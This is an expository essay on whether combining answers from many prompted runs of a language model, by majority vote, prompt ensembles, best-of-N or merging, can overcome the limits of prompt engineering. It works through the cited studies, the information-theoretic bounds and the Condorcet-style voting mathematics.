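# Can combining answers from many prompted copies of a language model overcome the limits of prompt engineering?

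## Prompts, samples and ways of combining answers

A large language model is a program that has learned from a great deal of text to continue whatever text it receives. The prompt is the text it receives before it answers, including the developer's standing instructions, any worked examples, and the question itself. Prompt engineering means wording the prompt to improve the answers. It doesn't require retraining the model, but a small change of wording can change an answer, and some mistakes persist under every wording tried. A common remedy is to run the model many times and combine the answers. How well that works depends mostly on why the individual answers were wrong.

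### From a prompt to a sample

*Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) treats the prompt as an input x and the answer as an output y that the model generates according to a conditional probability, Pr(y | x). The same prompt can therefore lead to many different answers.

The randomness enters one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy customer-service system with four possible next tokens. The model gives each a raw score: 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating the case, 1.0 for asking a clarifying question and −1.0 for refusing. A formula called the softmax turns the scores z into probabilities:

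p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, which controls how random each sample is. At T = 1 the look-up has a probability of 0.637 and the refusal 0.019. At T = 0.5 these become 0.869 and 0.001, and at T = 2 they become 0.453 and 0.079. The software draws one token with these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model then computes new scores for the next token. An unlikely token drawn near the start can therefore change all the text that follows.

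A sample is one answer drawn in this way. A copy is a separate run of the model, with the same prompt as other runs or a different one. All copies have the same learned parameters, so a hundred copies are much less varied than a hundred people.

Temperature zero would mean dividing by zero, so software usually takes the top-scoring token every time instead. This removes most of the randomness, but some variation remains because servers process requests in changing batches, which slightly alters the results of the arithmetic. In one task in *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* (2025), the consistency of Mistral Large across repeated runs was 0.973 at temperature zero and 0.828 at 1.5; in another, it fell from 0.911 to 0.611. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, points out that taking the top token also hides uncertainty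 that sampling would have exposed, because it gives one firm-looking answer even where the probabilities were nearly equal.

Prompt engineering changes the distribution that answers are drawn from. Its usual tools are instructions ("Explain climate change to a ten-year-old in at most 500 words"), solved examples placed before the real question, roles ("You are a mathematician") and requests for step-by-step reasoning (the best known is "Let's think step by step"). Even simple changes can matter. In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) had a version of GPT-3 translate French into English. With the prompt format from GPT-3's original evaluation and no examples, it scored 18.7 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. With a prompt containing little more than the names of the two languages and a colon, it scored 33.3. Adding one solved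 example to that prompt lowered the score to 27.6, apparently because the model treated the example as part of a continuing story.

Their explanation is still a useful way to think about prompts. The model's distribution covers the ways any person might continue the text, so a good prompt has to be inconsistent with unwanted continuations. Aggregation instead takes one or more distributions as given and combines many samples from them to try to get a better answer.

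### One question, several set-ups

Xiao and Zhu use this question: if three friends each flip a fair coin once, what is the probability that exactly one of them gets heads? Three of the eight equally likely outcomes have exactly one head, so the answer is 3/8.

The simplest set-up is one prompt sampled many times. In the textbook's illustration, one sample lists the outcomes and arrives at 3/8. Another uses the binomial formula and gets 0.375. The last reasons that one of the three flips must be the head and answers 1/3. A majority vote returns the most frequent answer, even if it has less than half of the votes. Here it returns 3/8, provided the software recognises that 3/8 and 0.375 are equal. Researchers call this method self-consistency. The vote counts only final answers, so the sample that lists the outcomes gets a full vote even though it names the wrong ones as relevant before settling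 on the right three.

A prompt ensemble instead draws one sample from each of several wordings, such as the bare question, the question with a mathematician's role in front, and the question after two solved problems. Each wording has its own distribution of answers, so a wording that makes the 1/3 shortcut more likely affects only one vote. Xiao and Zhu suggest producing the variants by reordering the examples, having a model paraphrase the prompt, or translating it into another language. They also warn that stronger models may answer similar prompts in much the same way, which would leave little to gain.

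The two set-ups combine easily. Five wordings with twenty samples each give a hundred answers and take about as much compute as a hundred samples from one prompt. *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs* (Nowak, 2025) lists another variant, multi-agent debate, in which several instances of a model discuss the question before a rule combines their conclusions.

### Vote, average, select or merge

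Aggregation is any rule that turns several answers into one. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) divides such rules into selection, which returns one of the existing answers, and fusion, which makes a new one.

Voting selects the most common answer. It needs answers that can match each other, such as numbers, labels or multiple-choice letters. Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result, describes when extra votes help.

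Averaging is fusion for numbers. It fails on the coin question, where the mean of 0.375, 0.375 and 0.333 is 0.361, a wrong answer that none of the copies gave. Averaging suits ratings, forecasts and probabilities, where a nearly correct answer is still useful. It can also be applied while an answer is being generated. Xiao and Zhu describe a method that adds up a candidate token's log probabilities under all the prompts, then emits the token with the highest total. This produces a single answer that draws on every prompt, but only a user with access to the model's probabilities can do it.

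Best-of-N sampling chooses an answer by score instead of by vote. The user draws N samples and keeps the one that a scoring rule rates highest. The rule is often a reward model, a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. This method can select a correct answer that appears only once in fifty samples, which would almost never win a vote. It can also select a wrong answer that the scorer rates too highly.

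Merging takes a further model call. *LLMs Can Generate a Better Answer by Aggregating Their Own Responses* (2025) gives prompts for both merging and selection. The merging prompt contains the question and the candidate answers, and instructs the model to review them and give a correct answer with its reasoning. The selection prompt instructs the model to give only the number of the correct candidate. If every candidate is wrong, selection must fail, but merging can in principle still produce a new, correct answer. Some systems do both. *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of methods that combine different models, describes LLM-Blender, in which one trained component picks a subset of the answers and another writes the final text from them.

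### Three kinds of error

The 1/3 in the coin example is an error that varies from sample to sample, since the same prompt led to the right answer in other samples. Sampling repeatedly and taking a vote handles this kind of error well.

Other errors depend on how the prompt is worded. The standard arithmetic example is "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?" *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small and now old model, this question 1,000 times in each of three formats at temperature zero. The model was wrong every time in a question-and-answer format, 95% of the time in its own chat format, and never in a plain format. Repeating the question-and-answer prompt would therefore only add votes for the wrong number.

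Other errors are common to all copies, whatever the wording. Futurism's *In Its Confusion* shows ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 both saying that there is a seahorse emoji, which there is not, then producing unicorns and dragons while trying to display it. These few transcripts from 2025 are anecdotal, and nobody there tried every wording, but they illustrate a shared error: most copies give the same wrong answer, so a vote confirms it. Nowak measures self-consistency error on a yes-or-no question as min{p, 1 − p}, where p is the probability of a yes. This is the chance that a fresh sample disagrees with the model's more probable answer. If every copy says there is a seahorse emoji, that error is zero even though the answer is wrong.

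It can be hard to tell a wording error from a shared one, because the label depends on which wordings someone has tried. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, drew 15 samples per question and identified the wrong answers for which all 15 samples agreed with the temperature-zero answer. Across the Qwen and Llama families, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as models grew, while unanimous errors held steady or rose slightly. The samples all used the same wording of each question, so rephrasing might have corrected some of the unanimous errors. Changing the model often helps. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B got unanimously wrong.

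For averaged numbers the distinction has a simple algebraic form. Messing splits the variation in a model's outputs into parts and works out how each shrinks. Cut down to one question and one model, with V wordings and R samples of each, and with a term b added for the shared error, the expected squared error of the average is

b² + σ_w² / V + σ_s² / (V × R)

where σ_w² is the variance between wordings and σ_s² the variance between samples of one wording. Suppose the budget is 100 calls. The sampling term is σ_s²/100 however the calls are split. The wording term is untouched if all 100 go to one prompt, falls to a tenth with ten wordings of ten samples, and to a hundredth with 100 wordings. The b² stays put throughout. On this arithmetic it is always better to spread the calls over wordings, provided the wordings really are interchangeable. Messing requires them to keep the task, the answer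 format and the level of reasoning the same, and many of the prompts that engineers compare do not.

The size of each part varies a lot by task. In *BiAxisBias* (2026), pairs of answers to agree-or-disagree questions differed 7.0% of the time across equivalent wordings and 4.2% of the time across identical calls. More than half of the apparent sensitivity to wording would therefore have appeared without any change in wording, and with only eight models, the study's wider intervals for the effect of wording include zero. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, Messing found accuracy between 83.9% and 85.3% over four wordings. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with 10 prompts and 100 samples of each. The prompt explained 36% of the variance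 in the ideas' originality, and repeated sampling explained 11%. For the number of ideas, the figures were 4% and 34%. Averages like these can conceal single questions, such as the one about 9.11, where the format determines the answer.

### What "overcoming the limits" could mean

The lowest standard for overcoming the limits of prompt engineering is beating the average prompt. Someone with six candidate prompts and no way to test them can expect the mean of their accuracies from picking one at random, so a combination that beats the mean is useful. A higher standard is beating the best known prompt, which has to be found using questions with known answers. A fair comparison gives that prompt as many calls as the combination, rather than comparing one answer with a hundred. The most ambitious standard is producing what no single prompt produces reliably, such as a proof that appears in one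 sample out of a thousand and that a checking program then confirms.

The first two bars can be far apart. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away in order to wash the car. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Jo tried six prompts, 20 times each. The bare question scored 0%, and so did a version with a role. Facts about the user and the parked car brought 30%, a template that made the model state the situation and the task before answering brought 85%, the template with the facts 95%, and everything together 100%. (*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) reproduces the same mistake from Gemini and DeepSeek, so a different model is no guaranteed cure.)

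The mean of Jo's six scores is 52%. Taking one answer from each prompt and choosing the majority, with ties broken at random, would be right about 55% of the time, which is slightly better than the average prompt but much worse than the best. With a hundred samples from each prompt, "drive" would get about 52% of the pooled votes and would usually win. Without the best prompt, the share for "drive" would drop to 42%, so "walk" would win almost every time and the vote would do worse than a prompt picked at random from the remaining five. Twenty trials per prompt are too few to distinguish 52% from 48%, so the exact figures mean little, but the result does depend on which prompts are in the pool.

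The best known prompt has also been shown to be best only in the settings where it was tested. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) ran the template alone on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 and got 100 correct answers out of 100. When the template was placed inside two longer prompts like those companies deploy, it got 0 out of 20 correct in one and 6 out of 20 in the other. A combination that scores below the best prompt in testing could still be the safer choice in use, if its prompts do not all fail together in the new setting.

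## What a single prompt can and cannot control

The car-wash template worked perfectly on its own and failed completely inside one longer prompt. Most changes of wording have a much smaller effect. To measure it, a researcher has to change only the words around the question and run each version many times, because a single run can't separate the effect of the wording from the usual variation between samples.

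### How far rewording moves the answers

In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test in biology, physics and chemistry on which people with doctorates in the subject score about 65%. They asked each model every question 100 times with each of four prompts, at temperature zero. The baseline prompt told the model how to phrase its answer ("The correct answer is ..."). Another prompt left that instruction out, and the other two began with "Please answer the following question" or "I order you to answer the following question".

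The size of the effect depends on what counts as passing a question. These are the differences in the share of questions passed, in percentage points:

| A question passes if | Format instruction, GPT-4o | Format instruction, GPT-4o mini | "I order" minus "Please", GPT-4o | "I order" minus "Please", GPT-4o mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| all 100 runs are right | +8.6 | +12.1 | 0.0 | +1.5 |
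| at least 90 are right | +5.6 | +10.1 | +3.5 | +0.5 |
| at least 51 are right | +1.5 | −1.5 | +4.0 | −6.6 |

The format instruction clearly raised the number of questions that the models got right on every run. For questions they got right on a majority of runs, the differences were well within chance. The instruction therefore made the answers more uniform, but someone who takes a majority vote over many runs would gain little from it.

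Politeness made almost no difference on average, but it made a large difference on some individual questions. GPT-4o was right 61 points more often with "Please" on one question, and 63 points more often with "I order" on another. These are the extremes out of 198 questions, but with 100 runs of each prompt, chance can't produce gaps that large. On the first question, at least 61% of the polite runs must have been right and at most 39% of the commanding ones, so adding more runs of the commanding prompt to a vote would still have added mostly wrong answers.

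Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is a weak indicator of the quality of longer answers. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash produce ten rewrites of each of 12,000 instructions for tasks such as coding, creative writing and mathematics. Qwen-plus answered all 132,000 versions, including the originals, and Grok-4-fast scored the answers from 1 to 100. Across six kinds of task, the standard deviation of the scores ranged from 8.7 points for health questions to 14.2 for logic puzzles.

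Wording alone probably accounts for less than that. Some of the rewrites added typos, vague qualifiers or several sentences of irrelevant history, so they weren't pure rewordings. Qwen-plus answered each version only once, so the spread also includes ordinary variation between samples. Grok also had instructions to use the whole scale and to give different scores even to subtly different answers, which would widen the gaps between the scores of eleven answers of nearly equal quality.

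Xie and colleagues also found that scores varied less for instructions with higher averages. Their fitted line is mean = 93.6 − 1.083 × standard deviation, which accounts for 70% of the variance, and they call it a scaling law. Some of this relationship is arithmetic, because scores can't exceed 100. If ten versions score 90 and one scores 10, the low score reduces the mean to 83 and raises the standard deviation to 23. The fit doesn't show that stability causes quality or the reverse.

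Older measurements gave much bigger numbers. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis (Sadrieh, 2026), reviews several of them. Cao and colleagues (2024) found that Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9.38% with the worst prompt and 45.48 points higher with the best. Sclar and colleagues (2024) found gaps of up to 76 points from formatting alone, such as separators, capital letters and spacing. Greater size didn't reduce the variation within the Llama-2 chat family, where the standard deviation across prompts rose slightly, from 0.133 for the 7-billion-parameter model to 0.156 for the 70-billion one.

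Those figures are too old to be safely applied to current models. The newer studies don't settle the matter either, because GPT-4o was not the most advanced model even when Meincke and colleagues tested it, and Sadrieh's own experiments only cover models up to 8 billion parameters. In the 2026 results, Messing's rewordings barely changed accuracy on an exam benchmark, but the car-wash template stopped working when its surroundings changed. These results suggest that average scores on well-specified exam questions have become fairly steady, while results on single tasks can still flip. How often they flip in the strongest models of late 2026 is unknown.

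### Whether a good wording carries over

People usually choose a prompt by its average score on some test questions and then use it on others. This works if the same wording is best nearly everywhere. Sadrieh tested that assumption on four open models from the Llama and Qwen families, after training them in several ways. The test used 11 datasets, each with 5 to 15 templates, which are fixed wordings with a slot for the question.

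The method compares two gaps. The global gap is the difference in average score between the best and the worst template. The local gap takes the difference between the best and worst template on each question separately and then averages over questions. Suppose wording A gets questions 1, 2 and 3 right out of four, and wording B gets 1, 2 and 4. Both score 75%, so the global gap is zero, but half of the questions depend on the wording, so the local gap is 0.5. Sadrieh's measure is

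interaction fraction = 1 − (global gap / local gap)

which is 1 in this example. It would be 0 if one template were best and another worst on every question.

The average over datasets and models was 54%. It was above 70% on WiC, where the model judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. It was 15% on HellaSwag, where the model chooses the sensible ending to a story, because a few templates did consistently badly. The fraction was lower in the larger model of each family, at 53.4% versus 56.8% for Llama and 40.5% versus 65.6% for Qwen.

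So more than half of the sensitivity on single questions doesn't come from some wordings being generally better than others. It still may not be possible to learn which wording suits which question, because the measure counts every disagreement between templates, including haphazard flips on questions where the model was nearly undecided. Either way, it is worth discarding templates that fail everywhere, as on HellaSwag, but the template with the best average will still do worse than some other template on many questions, and nobody knows in advance which ones.

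Reusing a wording on another model is no safer. In the table above, the commanding prompt did better than the polite one on GPT-4o and worse on GPT-4o mini, though only the second difference is statistically significant. Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models on 39 tasks and found that paraphrasing the instructions changed the models' ranking, which means the paraphrases did not affect all models equally. Prompts that add structure may transfer between models better than prompts that change the tone. For instance, Jo's car-wash template worked well on two successive versions of Claude Sonnet when used on its own.

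Why do models react to wording at all when the meaning is the same? Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a mechanism. At each layer a model turns the prompt into a hidden state, a long vector of numbers from which later layers compute the probabilities of the next token. For two prompts with hidden states h₀ and h₁, a first-order approximation gives

|log p₁ − log p₀| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

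where p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities of the correct next token, and g measures how strongly that probability responds to small changes in h₀. If a model mapped all phrasings of a question to nearly the same place, the right-hand side would be close to zero. In Llama-3.2-3B the distance between equivalent prompts instead grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. An image classifier that Liu and Chu used for comparison mostly drew pictures of the same class together.

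This evidence is suggestive at best. A high upper limit allows a large difference but doesn't guarantee one, and the approximation only holds for states that are close together, which these aren't. The distances for the image classifier are between vectors scaled to equal length, while the formula uses unscaled ones, so part of the growth could come from the vectors getting longer. Liu and Chu also forced the two hidden states to be equal at a chosen layer, and sensitivity fell. That is stronger evidence that the differences matter, although making the two states equal would almost certainly bring the outputs closer. All the models had 4 billion parameters or fewer.

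### What the prompt leaves out

The prompts discussed so far stated the whole task and differed only in wording, but real requests often leave part of the task out. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers* (Mguni, Ma and Wang, 2026) treats the prompt as a channel with limited capacity between the user, who knows the task, and the model, which has to infer it.

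Their example is a patient describing pain. The true severity θ lies somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the right treatment depends on it. The patient reports a whole number from 1 to 10:

C = min{10, 1 + ⌊10θ⌋}

The brackets mean rounding down, so a patient at 0.41 and a patient at 0.49 both report 5. They need slightly different treatment, but the model receives the same text from both.

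The ideal prediction of how much treatment the patient needs is a normal distribution centred on θ, with a standard deviation σ that stands for unavoidable biological uncertainty. The model predicts a normal distribution with the same σ, centred on some value μ. Mguni and colleagues measure the loss by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, which in this case is (θ − μ)² / 2σ². For patients who report 5, the best μ is the midpoint, 0.45. Severities spread evenly over an interval of width 0.1 have an average squared distance from the midpoint of 0.1²/12, or 1/1200. The smallest possible expected loss is therefore

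1 / (2400σ²)

More training data or a better model can't reduce this, because the information that separates 0.41 from 0.49 never reached the model.

With σ = 0.1, this floor is about 0.04. With no report, the best guess would be 0.5 for everyone and the loss would be about 4.2, so the ten-point scale already removes 99% of that loss. A hundred-point scale would remove 99% of what is left. The limit in this example comes from the coarse scale, not from language itself, since a patient could also write "4.9, and worse at night".

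The general theorem concerns K equally likely tasks that are different enough for no single reading of the prompt to serve two of them well. Let B be the information about the task that survives both the user's phrasing and any rewriting inside the system. Then

expected loss ≥ αδ × [1 − (B + log 2) / log K]

whenever the bracket is positive. Here α is the probability that the user's task is one of the K, and δ is the least average loss from treating two of these tasks alike. The bracket comes from Fano's inequality, a standard result on how often a guess must be wrong when the evidence is limited. With 1,024 tasks and 5 bits of information it equals 1 − 6/10, so any method of guessing the task is wrong at least 40% of the time. The true figure can be much higher. If the prompt only shows which of 32 equal groups the task belongs to, which is exactly 5 bits, a guess within the group is wrong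 31 times out of 32.

The theorem takes B as given and doesn't estimate it for any actual model or user. A few sentences can hold far more than 5 bits, so in everyday use, people's reluctance to type out everything they want is more likely to be the problem than the capacity of language. A longer prompt helps only to the extent that the extra text narrows down the task.

### Why more samples cannot supply it

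Mguni and colleagues apply the information limit to one output. Extending it to many samples takes one short step. Write T for the task the user has in mind, C for the prompt and Y₁, …, Yₙ for the samples. Suppose the task can reach the answers only through the prompt. The random draws that make the samples differ have nothing to do with T, so to someone who already has the prompt, the samples give no further clue about T. The data processing inequality, by which no processing of a message can add information about its source, then gives

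I(T; Y₁, …, Yₙ) ≤ I(T; C)

where I stands for mutual information, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. The right-hand side doesn't contain n. A vote, an average or a merged answer is a further computation on the samples, so the same limit applies to it. A thousand samples can't recover an intention that the prompt doesn't convey.

In the pain example, suppose the patient's pain is at 0.49 and they report 5, and the model's estimates scatter around 0.45 with variance s². The average of n estimates has an expected squared error of s²/n + 0.04². Taking more estimates shrinks the first term towards zero but doesn't change the second, which is 0.0016. The second term is the shared error b² from Messing's formula, and here it would exist even if the model had no faults.

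Aggregation can still help a little with an ambiguous request. Suppose 60% of the people who type "summarise this report" want one paragraph and 40% want a page, and that the model's samples split in the same proportion. A single sample matches the user's preference with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. A majority vote over many samples nearly always returns the one-paragraph version, so it satisfies about 60% of users but almost none of those who wanted a page. No rule that uses only the samples can satisfy more than 60%.

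This limit applies when the prompt leaves unclear which task the user meant. Repeated sampling can still correct mistakes on a task that the prompt fully specifies, such as the three-coin question.

There are also ways to give the model more information about the task. If someone who knows the task writes several prompts separately, each may mention something the others omit, so together they can convey more than any one of them. Paraphrases that a model generates from the first prompt can't do this, because they add no information about the task. Mguni and colleagues suggest images, external memory and interaction with the user. A clarifying question is the simplest form of interaction. Letting the user choose among sampled drafts also adds information, but slowly, because a choice among n drafts conveys at most log₂ n bits, or three bits for eight drafts.

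Xie and colleagues also built an agent that rewrites vague prompts, adding technical terms and explicit directions. "Check the inputs" might become "Validate function parameters". On coding tasks, the average score rose from 77.2 to 83.2 and the standard deviation fell from 13.0 to 7.7. On creative writing, the standard deviation halved, but the average fell from 78.9 to 72.6. The agent's only input is the original prompt, so it has no other information about what the user wants. In one example, it turns a request to sort a list into a request for the QuickSort algorithm. This change makes the outputs more alike and helps if the user would have wanted QuickSort, but otherwise it puts the same wrong assumption into every copy's prompt.

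### Outputs that training rules out

Even a prompt that conveys the task perfectly can fail if safety or alignment constraints exclude the output the user wants. Mguni and colleagues derive a separate lower bound on the loss for this case. They model the constraints as a set of permitted predictions. If the ideal prediction lies outside the set, the loss is at least the distance from the ideal to the nearest permitted prediction.

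Their example is again medical and entirely benign. A clinician wants the probability that a patient needs urgent care, but in some contexts the system has a cap on how high a probability it may give. Suppose the right figure is 0.9 and the cap is 0.6. The best permitted answer is 0.6, and the loss is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.23

If this happens in a fifth of cases, the average loss over all cases is at least 0.045, even though the model interpreted every request correctly.

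Averaging can't remove this cap, because the mean of a hundred numbers that are all at most 0.6 is also at most 0.6. The same is true of the median and the most frequent answer. A user who knew about the cap could adjust the result upwards, but that correction would come from the user's knowledge, not the samples. It would also be imprecise, because true probabilities of 0.65 and 0.95 both come out as 0.6.

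The theorem assumes a hard constraint, under which some outputs have probability zero and no number of samples will produce them. In practice, training often makes an output rare rather than impossible, and then the number of samples matters. If an acceptable answer appears once in a thousand samples, the chance that it appears at least once in n samples is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 63% for a thousand samples and about 99% for 4,600. Someone who can recognise the answer could then pick it out, but a majority vote would discard it.

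### A prompt as a program

One theoretical result seems to contradict all these limits. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given*, proved that prompting is Turing-complete: a single transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models) of fixed size can compute any function that a computer can, given the right finite prompt. Each prompt works for inputs of any length, so it can't be a list of answers.

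The proof builds the transformer explicitly. Qiu and colleagues first define a simple computer with two tapes of zeros and ones. It can move along a tape, write a 0 or a 1, jump to another instruction depending on the current symbol, or halt. The researchers show that this machine can compute anything a Turing machine can, with little loss of speed. The prompt is the machine's program, written in a vocabulary of 23 tokens.

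The transformer then runs the program by writing out each step as text, much as a language model writes out its reasoning. These written steps are its only memory. To read a tape, it looks back through them, works out where the tape head was at each step, and retrieves the last symbol written at the current position. When it reaches the halt instruction, it prints the result between two markers. A calculation that takes t steps on an ordinary Turing machine takes on the order of t log t steps here.

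The theorem is about a model that Qiu and colleagues designed, choosing its weights by hand so that it executes programs. An ordinary language model gets its weights from predicting text, and the theorem doesn't imply that this training produces such an interpreter. The designed model always picks the top-scoring token and does exact arithmetic, so it makes no errors in long calculations. Its "hardmax" attention puts all of its weight on the best-matching earlier position, however long the text is, while ordinary attention spreads at least a little weight over every position.

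The theorem is also consistent with the information limit. A program states the task completely, so the model has nothing left to infer. For each computable task, a sufficient prompt exists for this machine, but the user still has to know the task exactly and write it down. The proof does rule out the general claim that fixed weights prevent a prompted transformer from being a universal computer.

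### Limits on ordinary text prompts

*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies transformers with ordinary attention. A hard prompt is made of normal tokens, unlike a soft prompt, which is a set of numerical vectors that an optimiser tunes and the model receives in place of words. In this set-up, the model's weights stay fixed, one prompt has to serve all the questions in a task, and the right answer to each question is one exact text. A prompt solves the task if it makes the model give those texts a high enough probability.

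Finding the best prompt is NP-hard, provided that the prompt's length is at most polynomial in the length of the answers. This means that no known method finds the best prompt quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The proof converts any instance of a known hard puzzle (finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions) into a transformer and a task, such that a good prompt exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. The result holds even for a task with a single question. However, it is a worst-case result about transformers constructed to encode puzzles, so it gives no reason to think that good prompts are hard to find for everyday tasks.

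Other theorems show that when the answer is much longer than the prompt, the prompt barely changes the answer's average probability per token, because its influence fades as the model's own output accumulates. Short prompts are also too few to produce every long answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are at most about 50,000¹⁰ prompts of ten tokens but 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ possible answers of a thousand tokens, so no ten-token prompt produces most of those answers. This limit matters less than it might seem to, because nearly all of those answers are gibberish and the theorem is about producing one particular text, whereas a user who wants an essay or a proof would accept many different ones.

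Very long prompts have the opposite problem. Every transformer has a prompt length beyond which the prompt largely overrides the question. If a prompt that long makes the model give a certain answer to one question, the model will give it almost as readily to any other question with the same length and last token. Yu and colleagues call this the "prompt dominating answer phenomenon". The threshold depends on the model and grows faster than the length of the answer, but the theorem doesn't give its value for any commercial system. Ordinary use must be well below it, because companies routinely place thousands of words of standing instructions before short questions and still get different answers to different questions. The failure of the car-wash template inside longer prompts looks similar, but competing instructions could explain it just as well as length.

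Between these extremes, prompts whose length is proportional to the answer's can avoid both problems, though Yu and colleagues show this only for some specially constructed transformers and tasks. They also show that, for some sets of questions, no transformer of their kind can produce every possible combination of answers from prompts of polynomial length. This is compatible with Turing-completeness because Qiu and colleagues built a different kind of transformer. It uses hardmax attention, which can single out one token of the question in an arbitrarily long text, while ordinary attention with fixed weights becomes less able to do so as the text grows.

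The result with the most practical use is about testing. A prompt that does well on N sample questions may have been lucky, and the risk grows with the number of prompts that someone tried. For a vocabulary of size V and prompts of up to L tokens, Yu and colleagues prove that the success rate on the sample is within ε of the true rate, with probability 1 − d, for every such prompt at once, if

N ≥ (√(8L ln(V + 1)) + √(½ ln(1/d)))² / ε²

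They also show that, in the worst case, N must grow in proportion to L. The guarantee holds only if the sample questions are drawn at random from the same source as the questions the prompt will later be used on, so it no longer applies when the prompt is used on a different kind of question.

For a prompt of 100 tokens, a vocabulary of 50,000, a tolerance of 10 percentage points and 95% confidence, the formula requires about 890,000 questions. The number is so large because the formula covers every possible text of that length, so the guarantee holds even if a program searches through all of them for one that happens to fit the sample. Someone who writes six candidate prompts before seeing the test questions needs far fewer. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its true value, about 275 questions are enough to get all six success rates within 10 points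 with the same confidence. With only 20 independent questions, the margin is about 37 points, too wide to tell which of the six prompts is best unless the differences are very large.

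## How a majority vote works and where it stops improving

A user who can't tell which of several prompts is best can pick one reasonable prompt, sample it many times and return the most frequent answer. The extra samples raise accuracy on some questions and lower it on others, depending on how the model's probability is spread over the possible answers.

### Two possible answers

The Marquis de Condorcet published the basic theorem on majority votes in 1785. It applies when a group chooses between two answers and each member independently picks the right one with the same probability p. If p is above one half, a larger group is more likely to be right, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows. A larger group is less likely to be right if p is below one half, so a single person does best.

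Samples from a fixed prompt fit these conditions better than people do, because they all come from one distribution and the software draws each one separately. For an odd number n of samples, the probability that the majority is right is

P_n(p) = Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n samples are right. With p = 0.6 and n = 3, the chance of three right answers is 0.216 and the chance of exactly two is 3 × 0.36 × 0.4 = 0.432, so the vote is right 64.8% of the time. Five samples give 68% and 25 give 85%. With p = 0.4, five samples give 32% and 25 give 15%.

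Two more samples can change the result only if the leading answer is ahead by a single vote. From this, Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, gets a short formula for the change in accuracy when the number of samples goes from 2m − 1 to 2m + 1:

C(2m − 1, m) × [p(1 − p)]^m × (2p − 1)

The last factor is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below. So on any one question, extra votes either keep raising accuracy or keep lowering it, by smaller and smaller amounts. At p = 0.6, going from one sample to three adds 4.8 percentage points, from three to five adds 3.5, and from five to seven adds 2.8. If a coin flip breaks ties, four samples are exactly as accurate as three.

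A majority vote needs many more samples when p, the chance that a single sample is right, is close to one half. At p = 0.6, a majority vote of 101 samples is right 98% of the time. At p = 0.51, it takes about 1,100 samples to be right even 75% of the time.

### Many possible answers

When a question has many possible answers, the right one can win without a majority. Suppose the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and each of ten wrong answers 7% of the time. A vote over 25 samples is then right roughly 90% of the time, because the wrong votes are split among ten answers. If the other 70% all went to one wrong answer, the same vote would be right less than 2% of the time.

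The effect appears with as few as three samples. Liu compares two questions on which the model is equally accurate. If that accuracy is 40% and the remaining 60% goes to a single wrong answer, a vote among three samples is right 35.2% of the time. If the 60% is split equally between two wrong answers, the vote is right 42.4% of the time. With more samples, the vote's accuracy falls towards zero when there is one wrong answer and rises towards 100% when there are two.

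*Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples from AVERITEC, a set of claims to fact-check with four possible verdicts. On one claim, GPT-3.5 gave the right verdict 67% of the time, so a vote over many answers gets it right. On another, it gave the right verdict 34% of the time and the same wrong verdict 56% of the time, so a large vote picks that wrong verdict.

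In each case the vote converges on the modal answer, which is the answer the model gives most often to a question under a given prompt. The speed depends mainly on the modal answer's lead over the runner-up. Let γ be that lead, as a difference in probability, and A the number of answers that can occur. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that a vote over n independent samples returns the modal answer with probability at least

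1 − (A − 1) e^(−nγ²/2)

Under this bound, halving the lead means four times as many samples for the same guarantee. The bound is cautious. In the example with ten scattered wrong answers, it guarantees only a 29% chance of success with 100 samples. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) has a sharper one, in which the probability of error is at most the sum, over all wrong answers, of

e^(−n(√p₁ − √p_k)²)

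where p₁ is the probability of the right answer and p_k that of each wrong one. For the same example this guarantees 99.7%. If some wrong answer is more likely than the right one, the same expression limits the chance that the vote is right. On the second AVERITEC claim, that chance is at most 6.5% with 100 samples.

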